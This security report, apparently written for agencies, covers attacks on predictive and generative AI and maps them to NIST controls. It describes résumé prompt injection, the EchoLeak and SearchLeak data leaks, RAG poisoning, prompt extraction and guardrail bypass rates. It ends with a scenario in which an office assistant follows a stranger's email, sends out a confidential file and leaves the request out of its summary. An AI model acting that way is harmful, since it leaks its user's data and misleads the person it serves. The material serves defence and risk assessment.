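The most dangerous error, making a failing engine look healthy, was harder to produce on the simulated data. The attack could typically raise a forecast by 8.8 cycles but lower it by 67. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that a missed failure costs $50,000 and an unnecessary intervention $200, so it is fortunate that the attack was better at causing the less expensive error. This imbalance is specific to the model they studied, and an agency would have to test its own model.

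### Can anyone guarantee that a model resists evasion?

Certified robustness means a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a particular answer. For the pump that scored 0.6, the proof took one line of arithmetic. Neural networks are harder to certify. Formal verification tools can check small ones, but they become slow and need much more computing power as the networks grow.

Randomised smoothing scales better. The defender adds different random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the model on them and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies agree, no change with an overall length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where σ is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and 90% agreement, this limit is about 0.32. The attack on the linear model changed 100 features by 0.05 each,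 a length of 0.5, so the guarantee would not cover it. Doubling the noise would raise the limit to 0.64 if agreement stayed at 90%, but more noise also blurs the differences between healthy and failing pumps, which tends to lower both accuracy and agreement.

Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and note that smoothing typically certifies only some inputs. An agency can at least define a small change to a sensor reading, but it is hard to see what noise would mean in a résumé's job title, where adding one word can change "nurse" to "nurse manager".

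### Getting past a résumé screen

Some organisations now use language models to sort applicants. The task is still predictive because the output is a label, but the input can contain instructions as well as evidence. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, built a test from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. They asked models to rate 150 pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match, then planted text in the profiles and counted how often the rating rose.

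The attacks used four kinds of text: a direct instruction to rate the candidate highly, hidden keywords from the job advertisement, a hidden job history, and a hidden notice that the employer had relaxed the requirements. Each was tested in four positions, such as the end of the résumé. Averaged over the four kinds, the attacks raised ratings in about 95% of cases for GPT-5 Mini at its minimal reasoning setting, and in 17% to 26% at its high setting, depending on the position. The false notice of relaxed requirements was especially effective against some models. On Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned off, it worked 81.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for hidden keywords. Newer models have since replaced these, so the gap between reasoning settings is more useful than the rates themselves. An agency could easily overlook that gap when it chooses the cheaper setting.

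Some rises may also be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, and a language model at those settings can rate the same résumé differently from one run to the next.

The defences made attacks less successful but also led to more rejections of honest applicants. Mu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. In their comparison of defences, this lowered attack success by 10.1 percentage points and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Extra training to recognise foreign instructions did somewhat better, lowering attack success by 15.4 points and increasing false rejections by 10.4%. Together, the two defences lowered attack success by 26.3 points. The added sentence alone worked far better for GPT-5 Mini at the minimal setting, where it lowered attack success from about 95% to 32%.

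An easier first step would be to give the model only the text visible to a person. Much of the planted text was white on a white background, in zero-size font or in comments in the file's code, and removing it should not disadvantage honest applicants. This would not catch visible instructions or lies about experience. NIST's list of candidate controls includes SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. An agency can apply both restrictions for maintenance, but for recruitment it can restrict only the format, because it cannot limit applications to trusted sources.

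### Poisoning, and models that learn from their own results

Poisoning changes what the model learns. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels training examples, for instance by recording failed bearings as sound. The attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the training data to ruin the whole model, and the loss of accuracy is usually easy to see.

Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it affects only a few chosen cases, or one group of them, such as every pump from a single manufacturer. An attacker needs more false records to target a larger group, and only a few for a small one. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for defenses against attacks on whole groups.

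A backdoor is a trigger that the model learns to associate with one answer. The attacker must place the trigger in the training data and again in the input when the model is used. Outsiders could do both in NIST's recruitment scenario, because the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires, and the résumés that applicants write later become training examples. Applicants do not decide who gets hired, so this would be a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct.

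A simple hiring classifier might multiply a candidate's odds by how much more common each phrase is among past hires than among past rejections. Suppose it learns from 200 hires and 1,800 rejections, and ten of the hires are well-qualified accomplices who put the name of an invented certificate on their résumés. No rejected candidate used the phrase. To avoid dividing by zero, the classifier adds one to the counts of résumés with and without the phrase in each group. It estimates that the phrase appears in 11 of 202 successful résumés and 1 of 1,802 unsuccessful ones, a ratio of about 98. A weak candidate whose odds were 1 to 99 can now add the certificate and reach roughly even odds. If 40 rejected applicants had also used the phrase, the ratio would be only 2.4.

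A larger model would base its predictions on more features, and ten capable accomplices are hard to find, so the attack is less practical than it may appear from the arithmetic. Still, the example shows that a rare phrase that almost always goes with success is a warning sign.

Retraining also preserves mistakes. The organisation never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so it gets no record that would correct a wrong rejection. In maintenance, a missed failure is eventually discovered, at some expense, when the part breaks, but a false alarm may never be, because once a crew has replaced a part nobody finds out how long it would have lasted unless someone inspects it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit retraining deliberately. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent data because normal readings drift with time.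 An attacker can feed in false signals during retraining so that the detector treats the same signals as normal when the real attack comes.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured a related weakness in their own physics check. The check uses accepted forecasts as its reference, so an attacker who moves the forecast a little at a time moves the reference too. An attacker with one attempt could cause a false alarm in 4.6% of healthy windows, while one who moved the forecast gradually could do so in 63.8%. Resetting the reference at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. Resetting it every 50 cycles gave 65.5%, slightly worse than no resets, because the old reference no longer described the engine. The model did not retrain in this test, but a system that updates itself also needs some evidence that an attacker cannot alter.

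For the maintenance model, this could be a mechanic's signed inspection report. For recruitment, it might be a fixed set of past applications, rated by several people and never used in training. The agency would test each new version on this set before release. SR-04 (Provenance) and CM-03 (Configuration Change Control), both on NIST's candidate list, could support these measures by recording where each training record came from and who approved the update.

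Certified defences exist for poisoning as well. One kind divides the training records into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. An added record can enter only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 50 models split 40 to 10, an attacker would need at least 15 added records to produce even a tie. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which would hardly be enough for an agency with a few hundred hires.

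### What a model's answers reveal

Membership inference is an attack that reveals whether a record was in a model's training set. A hiring model is trained on records of past applicants, so an employer could use the attack to learn that a current employee had applied for another job.

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) exploits this. The attacker trains a set of "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without it, and measures how confident each is about the record. This gives two distributions of confidence, and the attacker checks which one better explains the real model's confidence to infer whether the record was in its training data.

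Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, adapted such attacks to tabular foundation models. These models do not train on an organisation's data. They receive a small table of labelled records along with each question, much as a language model receives a prompt, and the attacker tries to learn who is in the table. Across five datasets, with the attacker allowed to accuse 1% of non-members wrongly, the results depended heavily on access:

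- An attacker who saw only the predicted labels identified 1.4% of members, barely better than the 1% that guessing would give.
- An attacker who saw probabilities and used LiRA identified 9.9%.
- An attacker who saw only labels but could add records to the table identified 29.7%.
- An attacker who saw probabilities and could add records identified 75.4%.

With fairly little effort, an agency can have the model return a label instead of a probability. This removes much of the passive attacker's advantage without changing the model's accuracy, though staff lose some information about the certainty of each prediction. It is even more important to keep outsiders' records out of the table.

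The percentages can make the danger look greater than it is when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the data. The 9.9% attack correctly identifies 99 of them but wrongly flags 990 others, so only one in eleven of the people flagged is in the data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) makes this objection and reports that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken LiRA without reducing the model's accuracy. The records that appeared most exposed also varied between repeated runs. These findings are reassuring for models an agency trains in the usual way, but probably less so for tabular foundation models, which take the private records as input instead of training on them.

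Reconstruction attacks recover the content of records, and the simplest require only two averages. If 20 new employees have a mean test score of 80, and the mean falls to 79.5 when another joins, the newcomer scored 69.5 (21 × 79.5 − 20 × 80). Attacks on trained models are harder. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that produces a typical member of a class instead of a real person, one that recovers training examples from the parameters of small neural networks, and one that recovers a record if the attacker already has all the others. For a hiring model, attribute inference may be a more realistic worry. In this attack, someone who knows most of a record works out a sensitive field.

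In model extraction, an attacker copies the model itself. An attacker who learns the linear model's weights from the 101 queries has a complete copy of it. Logistic regression, a common choice for credit and hiring scores, is as easy to copy if it returns a probability p, because ln(p/(1 − p)) equals w·x + b. Researchers first copied models from commercial prediction services about a decade ago. Attackers generally can't copy complex networks exactly, but a rough copy is enough for practising evasion. An intruder can also copy a model without querying it by stealing the file of weights.

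### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases, usually by adding random noise. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record and any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set from one dataset is at most exp(ε) times the probability from the other, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

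The definition leads straight to a limit on membership inference. Let the set contain every result that would make the attacker say "member". If the person's record is in the data, the probability of such a result is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it is not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most about 2.7% of members, whatever their computing power or knowledge. This guarantee applies to a single record. If someone applied three times and so has three records in the data, the limit for that person rises to exp(3) × 1%, or about 20%.

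At ε = 10 the formula allows more than 22,000%, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. Large values are still common in practice because they preserve accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US Census release used 19.61. Wahdany and colleagues measured accuracy on five two-class datasets of between 748 and 5,404 records. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on which guessing would score 50%.

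| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Standard private training (DP-SGD) | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |

TabPATE, a method proposed in the same paper, divides the private records among several copies of the model. The copies vote on labels for invented records, and noise is added to the votes. Only the invented records and their labels are then used. At ε = 1, the model loses most of its value. At ε = 10, it loses 5.5 points, and on the one dataset with published curves, LiRA's success fell from 10.9% to nearly the level of guessing.

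The useful setting therefore has good test results but almost no formal guarantee, while the setting with a strong guarantee produces a model that few agencies would want. Larger datasets should ease this conflict because each record affects the model less, but many agencies' hiring datasets are probably no larger than these. Vassilev and colleagues recommend supplementing the theory with test attacks. An overlay that includes SI-19(06), Differential Privacy, should call for both the value of ε and the results of these attacks, because the label "differentially private" is very little information on its own.

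For maintenance, the control is rarely worth the loss of accuracy. When TabPATE predicted quantities instead of classes at ε = 10, its average error over eight datasets rose from 0.41 to 0.76, on a scale where always predicting the mean would score about 1. Sensor readings seldom concern a person, so there is also less to protect.

### Do these attacks happen outside laboratories?

Most of these results come from researchers attacking their own models, often with more knowledge than a real attacker would have. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice and that many evasion attacks exist only as demonstrations, but they also document several real cases.

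In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that US state workforce agencies used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, showed videos of others or used deepfakes. The count doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded, but federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

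Among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

Documented poisoning attacks have followed a similar pattern. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour, and someone submitted many variants of a ransomware family to VirusTotal to make it misclassify them. Both services kept learning from material that outsiders sent, as NIST's recruitment model would.

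The objection therefore applies more to the sophisticated methods than to the threat. People who have something to gain and can submit their own data try whatever is easy. Job applicants screened by a recruitment model meet both conditions and can easily hide keywords in their applications, so an agency should expect this from the first day. None of the documented cases involves an attack on a maintenance model. Anyone able to alter its sensor readings has already broken into the plant's systems and may have more direct ways to do damage. For that model, it makes sense to spend first on controlling access to the sensors and stored readings, then on physically checking the forecasts, and only then on making the model more robust.

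## What new threats come with a model that generates text?

A generative model can produce any text, so an attacker who steers it can make it mislead a reader, disclose documents that the reader's account can open, or pass harmful markup to the software that displays the answer. Most of these attacks rely on prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Hidden text in a résumé can also trick a screening model, but only into choosing the wrong label from a small set.

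### Why a language model can follow an attacker's text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, to compute a probability for each possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. In an internal assistant that uses RAG, the first 300 tokens might be the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The next 20 might be an employee's question, and the next 3,000 might be passages that the software retrieved. All of these tokens go into the same calculation, and nothing in it restricts instructions to the first 300.

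Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the system prompt priority. This helps, but the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on the UK National Cyber Security Centre's blog in December 2025, warns against expecting a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". An organisation can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

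RAG makes the problem worse. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), attacks through retrieved text succeed because RAG systems typically give that text extra weight. Reducing that weight is hard because RAG is meant to make the model answer from the retrieved documents.

### Jailbreaking, direct injection and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get content that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a direct injection, a user types text meant to override a particular application's instructions, such as a benefits assistant's limits on which topics it may discuss. The methods overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. In an indirect injection, an attacker who may have no access to the system puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and the software later adds that text to another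 person's prompt.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which go against the intent of the model's designer, from injections, which go against the intent of the user and usually harm that user by leaking private data or changing files. Indirect injection is probably the greater worry for an internal assistant, because an agency knows who its staff are and can log what they type, but has no such control over a stranger who sends an email.

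*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence that inspects only the user's question will miss an indirect injection, in which the harmful text arrives later with the retrieved passages.

### From one email to leaked files

The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, named the flaw EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

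The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malicious code. Its instructions to Copilot are worded as a business request to the employee, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts doesn't block it. Later the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email along with confidential files, and the software puts them all in one prompt. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer with a link to an image, whose web address contains details from the files. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address and those details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most a broken image.

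Two other safeguards should have prevented the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The page that displayed the answers could load images only from approved domains, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total, but recorded no exploitation. EchoLeak shows that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but it is not evidence of how often anyone attempts one.

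Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to SP 800-53 controls, including SI-08 (Spam Protection), SI-10 (Information Input Validation), AC-04 (Information Flow Enforcement), AC-06 (Least Privilege), SC-07 (Boundary Protection) and AU-12 (Audit Record Generation). All six are in the moderate baseline, so an agency could have counted them all as met and still been vulnerable. For example, most assessors would say Copilot satisfied AC-06 because it read only files that the employee had a right to read. But the sender of the email, who had no right to read those files, decided where their contents went.

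One of Reddy and Gujral's main remedies is to separate outsiders' text from internal documents in the prompt. In a strict version, software would never put an outside email and a confidential file into the same prompt. EchoLeak would then fail, but the assistant could no longer use internal records to draft a reply to a customer. A milder version labels the outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The assistant could still draft such replies, but the protection would again depend on the model's behaviour.

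### Poisoning a document store

A document in a shared store can affect every user whose question retrieves it, while an email reaches only one person's mailbox. According to *A Layered Security Framework*, an attacker can add a document to the store by publishing a web page that the store indexes, or by submitting one through a legitimate channel such as a product review or a support ticket. At a federal agency, that channel might be a public comment on a proposed rule or a message to a help desk.

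The attack succeeds only if the software retrieves the planted text and the text then changes the answer. The software typically retrieves only the few passages that the embedding model places closest to the question. If it retrieves five, an attacker who can predict a common question might supply all five. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG systems in which agents control the search, cites an experiment in which as few as five crafted documents produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that a single optimised text, once retrieved, could consistently take over a system's behaviour.

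Both results suggest that an agency should focus on who can add documents. The chatbot at NIST's cybersecurity centre answers only from the centre's own publications, so an attacker would have to break in or get a false passage through the publication process. But an assistant that searches support tickets accepts text from anyone. The agency could store vetted documents separately from text like this and use only the vetted documents to answer questions on subjects such as security policy or payments.

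Some poisoned documents contain false information but no instructions. For example, a support ticket might say that the help desk has a new telephone number for password resets, when the number belongs to the attacker. An assistant that repeats the number is working as designed, and a detector that searches for hidden commands will find none. An employee is more likely to notice the fraud if the answer names its source, because a support ticket is an odd place to announce a new number. SR-04 (Provenance) would also help if it recorded who supplied each passage.

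### Hidden prompts, memorised text and other people's data

Attackers can also get information out of a model by asking for it. Pillitteri and Vassilev list prompt extraction, data extraction, membership inference and leaks from user interactions among the risks for generative AI. Membership inference has the same aim here as it does against a predictive model.

Prompt extraction reveals the system prompt. The model needs this text to work, and an attacker can try to override any instruction to keep it secret. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists leaked system prompts among the results of successful injection, along with manipulated answers. The damage depends on what the developer put in the prompt. A leaked request for polite answers is harmless, but a leaked database password could give an attacker access to another system. It is sensible to write the system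 prompt as though users will read it, and to keep passwords in software that the model cannot query.

Data extraction recovers text that the model memorised in training. A model is more likely to memorise a string that appears many times in its training data. An attacker who knows how a record begins can supply the opening and see whether the model completes it. Suppose 20 tokens follow the opening, and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99. It will reproduce all 20 about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If the probability is only 0.5 per token, the chance falls to about one in a million.

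For most agencies, the risk of a model revealing memorised text comes mainly from further training on their own documents. A vendor's general model cannot have memorised an agency's case files if it never trained on them. If the agency fine-tunes the model on those files, even users without access to the originals may be able to recover parts of them. RAG is easier to control because an administrator can delete a document from the store so that searches no longer return it, while removing memorised text from a model's weights may require retraining.

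RAG can still leak information from one user to another. Developers often give the search program its own account, which can read every document in the store. If the program doesn't check who is asking, a junior employee's question about salaries might retrieve a file that only managers should see. Telling the model in the system prompt to protect confidential files is a poor fix, because the file is already in the prompt. The software should check the employee's permissions before it retrieves anything. Saved conversations can also leak, since a model trained on one customer's prompts, or an assistant whose memory several people share, could repeat a confidential detail to the wrong person.

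### Output that other software trusts

Unlike a false or indiscreet answer, which does harm when someone reads it, some outputs can do harm as soon as software handles them, as the image link in EchoLeak did. Researchers had already found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Exploiting that flaw required the user to click a link, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Amazon dealt with a related problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer turning web addresses into clickable links, a blunt measure that does not depend on recognising an attack.

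In June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft site, which contained a search request written by the attacker. This put the harmful instructions where the user's own question would normally be. As The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains, Copilot made its output safe only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had requested the attacker's image. The request passed through Microsoft's Bing, which was on the list of approved domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no evidence of malicious use.

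SearchLeak got a severity score of 6.5, well below EchoLeak's, because it needed a click. Both attacks ended in much the same way, with an image request that an approved Microsoft service forwarded to an outside server. A list of approved domains gives little protection if one of those domains will fetch any address it receives.

Database queries need similar care. An assistant might turn a question such as "How many claims did we pay in May?" into an SQL query that other software runs. The standard protection against SQL injection does not help when the model writes the query. The agency can instead run the query from an account that can only read data, and only the rows that the employee is allowed to see. An injected instruction to delete the claims table would then fail even if the model wrote a query to do it.

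The SP 800-53 control for this kind of problem is SI-15, Information Output Filtering, which requires an organisation to check that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. None of the SP 800-53B baselines include it, so an overlay for generative AI should add it, with instructions to check links, markup and code before any other program can act on them. When software uses a model's output to send messages or change files, the assistant has become an agent, and a successful injection can trigger those actions as well as leak data.

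### Guardrails against attackers who adapt

A guardrail is a filter, classifier or trained refusal meant to block harmful inputs or outputs. Developers usually test guardrails on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. Their automated methods generated an attack, scored the result, and used the score to write a better attack. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

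The table gives their success rates. They used different tests for different defences, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
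| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
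| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The attack success rates previously reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 96% under adaptive attacks. When Nasr and colleagues used the fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1% against both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The anomaly detector for jet engines also had a perfect result until the attacker adapted. Spotlighting closely resembles the milder version of Reddy and Gujral's remedy, so an agency should not rely on labels alone to prevent another EchoLeak.

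In a comparison on selected defences and scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Many of the human-written injections looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so a classifier strict enough to block them would also block a good deal of legitimate text.

The experiments gave the attackers some advantages that an outsider would often lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed them large amounts of computing power and, in the automated attacks on classifiers, let them see each classifier's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback and may never learn whether the attack worked. But an attacker can subscribe to many commercial assistants and practise on them in private. The percentages are best read as evidence that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, not as a prediction of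 how many real attacks will succeed.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, though adding more of them did not solve the problem. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. In an overlay, a guardrail can therefore count towards SI-10, but it should never be the only protection between outside text and confidential files.

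### Results for 2026 models

Newer models resist injection much better. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others, and that repeating an attack on those gained little.

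In July 2026, indirect prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. The rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. The improvement over Opus 4.5 is large, although the comparison is rough because the attacks may have changed. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

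OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show that the route of a prompt injection attack greatly affects how often it succeeds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times as often, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the other two models. An agency that reads only the figure for direct attacks would underestimate the risk to an assistant that reads email.

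Jailbreaking has also become harder. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve, though OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch misuse that the model does not refuse.

Such additional layers can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. Without safeguards, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5%, and when Anthropic also turned off the model's extended reasoning, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. However, a sample of 129 cannot establish a rate of zero. If 2.3% of similar environments were vulnerable, a sample of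 that size would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Opus 5 did far better without added safeguards, with a rate of 3.7% in browser tests, according to The Decoder. The rate fell to zero when Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The smaller Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93% without these safeguards, so the more capable model was less safe on this test.

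*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports safety regressions in Mythos 5, including weaker blocking of prompt injection. An agency therefore cannot assume that an update will make its assistant safer, and should repeat its injection tests before each model change. An overlay could specify these tests under CM-04 (Impact Analyses).

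Nasr and colleagues studied older models and gave attackers more freedom, so the low rates for 2026 models do not contradict their results. But the low rates make it wrong to apply a figure such as 95% to a current product. A success rate is useful to a buyer only if it comes with the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and whether the attacker could adapt. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on its connectors, the links to other services. Tests of this kind made the 12 defences look strong.

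### What NIST's June 2026 proof establishes

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its attack taxonomy, asks in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) whether any fixed set of guardrails can block every prompt that an organisation's policy forbids. Vassilev defines guardrails broadly to include training, filters and monitoring. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

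The proof adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. Vassilev also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.

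The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" must be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If the checker could verify the statement for at least one of these prompts, someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.

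This search program needs only a fixed amount of code, plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

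The theorem thus shows that no checker can establish some truths about forbidden prompts. But the truths in the proof concern the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore requires a further step. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt has an infinite set of forbidden prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet no prompt evades it.

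A useful assistant has to answer some prompts. The conclusion would follow if no finite set of rules could separate harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary language. Vassilev gives good reasons to believe this. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues also support this view. These arguments are strong, but they rest on the ambiguity of language and on experience with attacks, and the theorem adds little.

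Vassilev also proves a version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In principle, someone could test every prompt that fits, but Vassilev observes that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so. This resource limit probably matters more to an agency than the theorem, because it applies even to questions that a checker could settle.

If every fixed set of guardrails has a hole, an organisation cannot test a system once and consider it secure. In a press release of June 9, 2026, NIST therefore recommends that red teams keep searching for prompts that get through, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev notes that the proof contains no method for constructing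 an attack, and that an updated policy may stop prompts that worked against the old one.

This is sound advice, and the test results alone would justify it. The proof does not show how often attacks succeed, how long they take to find or how much harm they do. It would apply equally to an assistant that fails on one prompt in a trillion and to one that fails on half of them. It also does not limit what an agency can achieve by withholding information from the model. An assistant that cannot retrieve personnel files and was not trained on them cannot disclose their contents, whatever the prompt.

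The moderate baseline includes CA-07 (Continuous Monitoring), SI-02 (Flaw Remediation) and IR-04 (Incident Handling), which cover much of the work that NIST recommends. CA-08 (Penetration Testing), whose enhancement CA-08(02) covers red-team exercises, is only in the high baseline. The moderate baseline would therefore not require an agency with a moderate-impact assistant to search for new attacks unless the overlay added that requirement.

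## What changes when the model can act?

EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through a flaw in how other software displayed the answer. An attack on an AI agent needs no such flaw, because the agent's owner has already given it tools that send messages, edit files or change calendars. The attacker only has to make the model request the wrong action. In agent hijacking, the attacker does this with a prompt injection, usually placed in an email, web page or file that the agent reads.

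### How one email hijacks an office assistant

Suppose a contracting officer at a federal agency uses an assistant like the "enterprise copilot" in NIST's single-agent use case. It has tools to read her mail, search her files and send messages from her account. She asks it to go through her new mail and handle anything routine. In one message, a stranger who claims to be updating a supplier's records asks for the bid comparison for the cleaning contract to be sent to an outside address, and adds that no summary needs to mention the request.

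1. The model requests the new mail. The software fetches it and puts every message, including the stranger's, in the model's prompt.
2. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the job and asks for a search of the officer's files. The software finds the bid comparison and returns it.
3. The model writes a request to send the document to the outside address, and the software sends it.
4. The model tells the officer about the other messages and leaves out the stranger's.

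Every access check correctly allows these actions, because the officer is permitted to open the file and write to suppliers, and the document has left the agency before she reads anything. A chatbot without tools could have given her a misleading summary of the same email, but she would have had a chance to question it.

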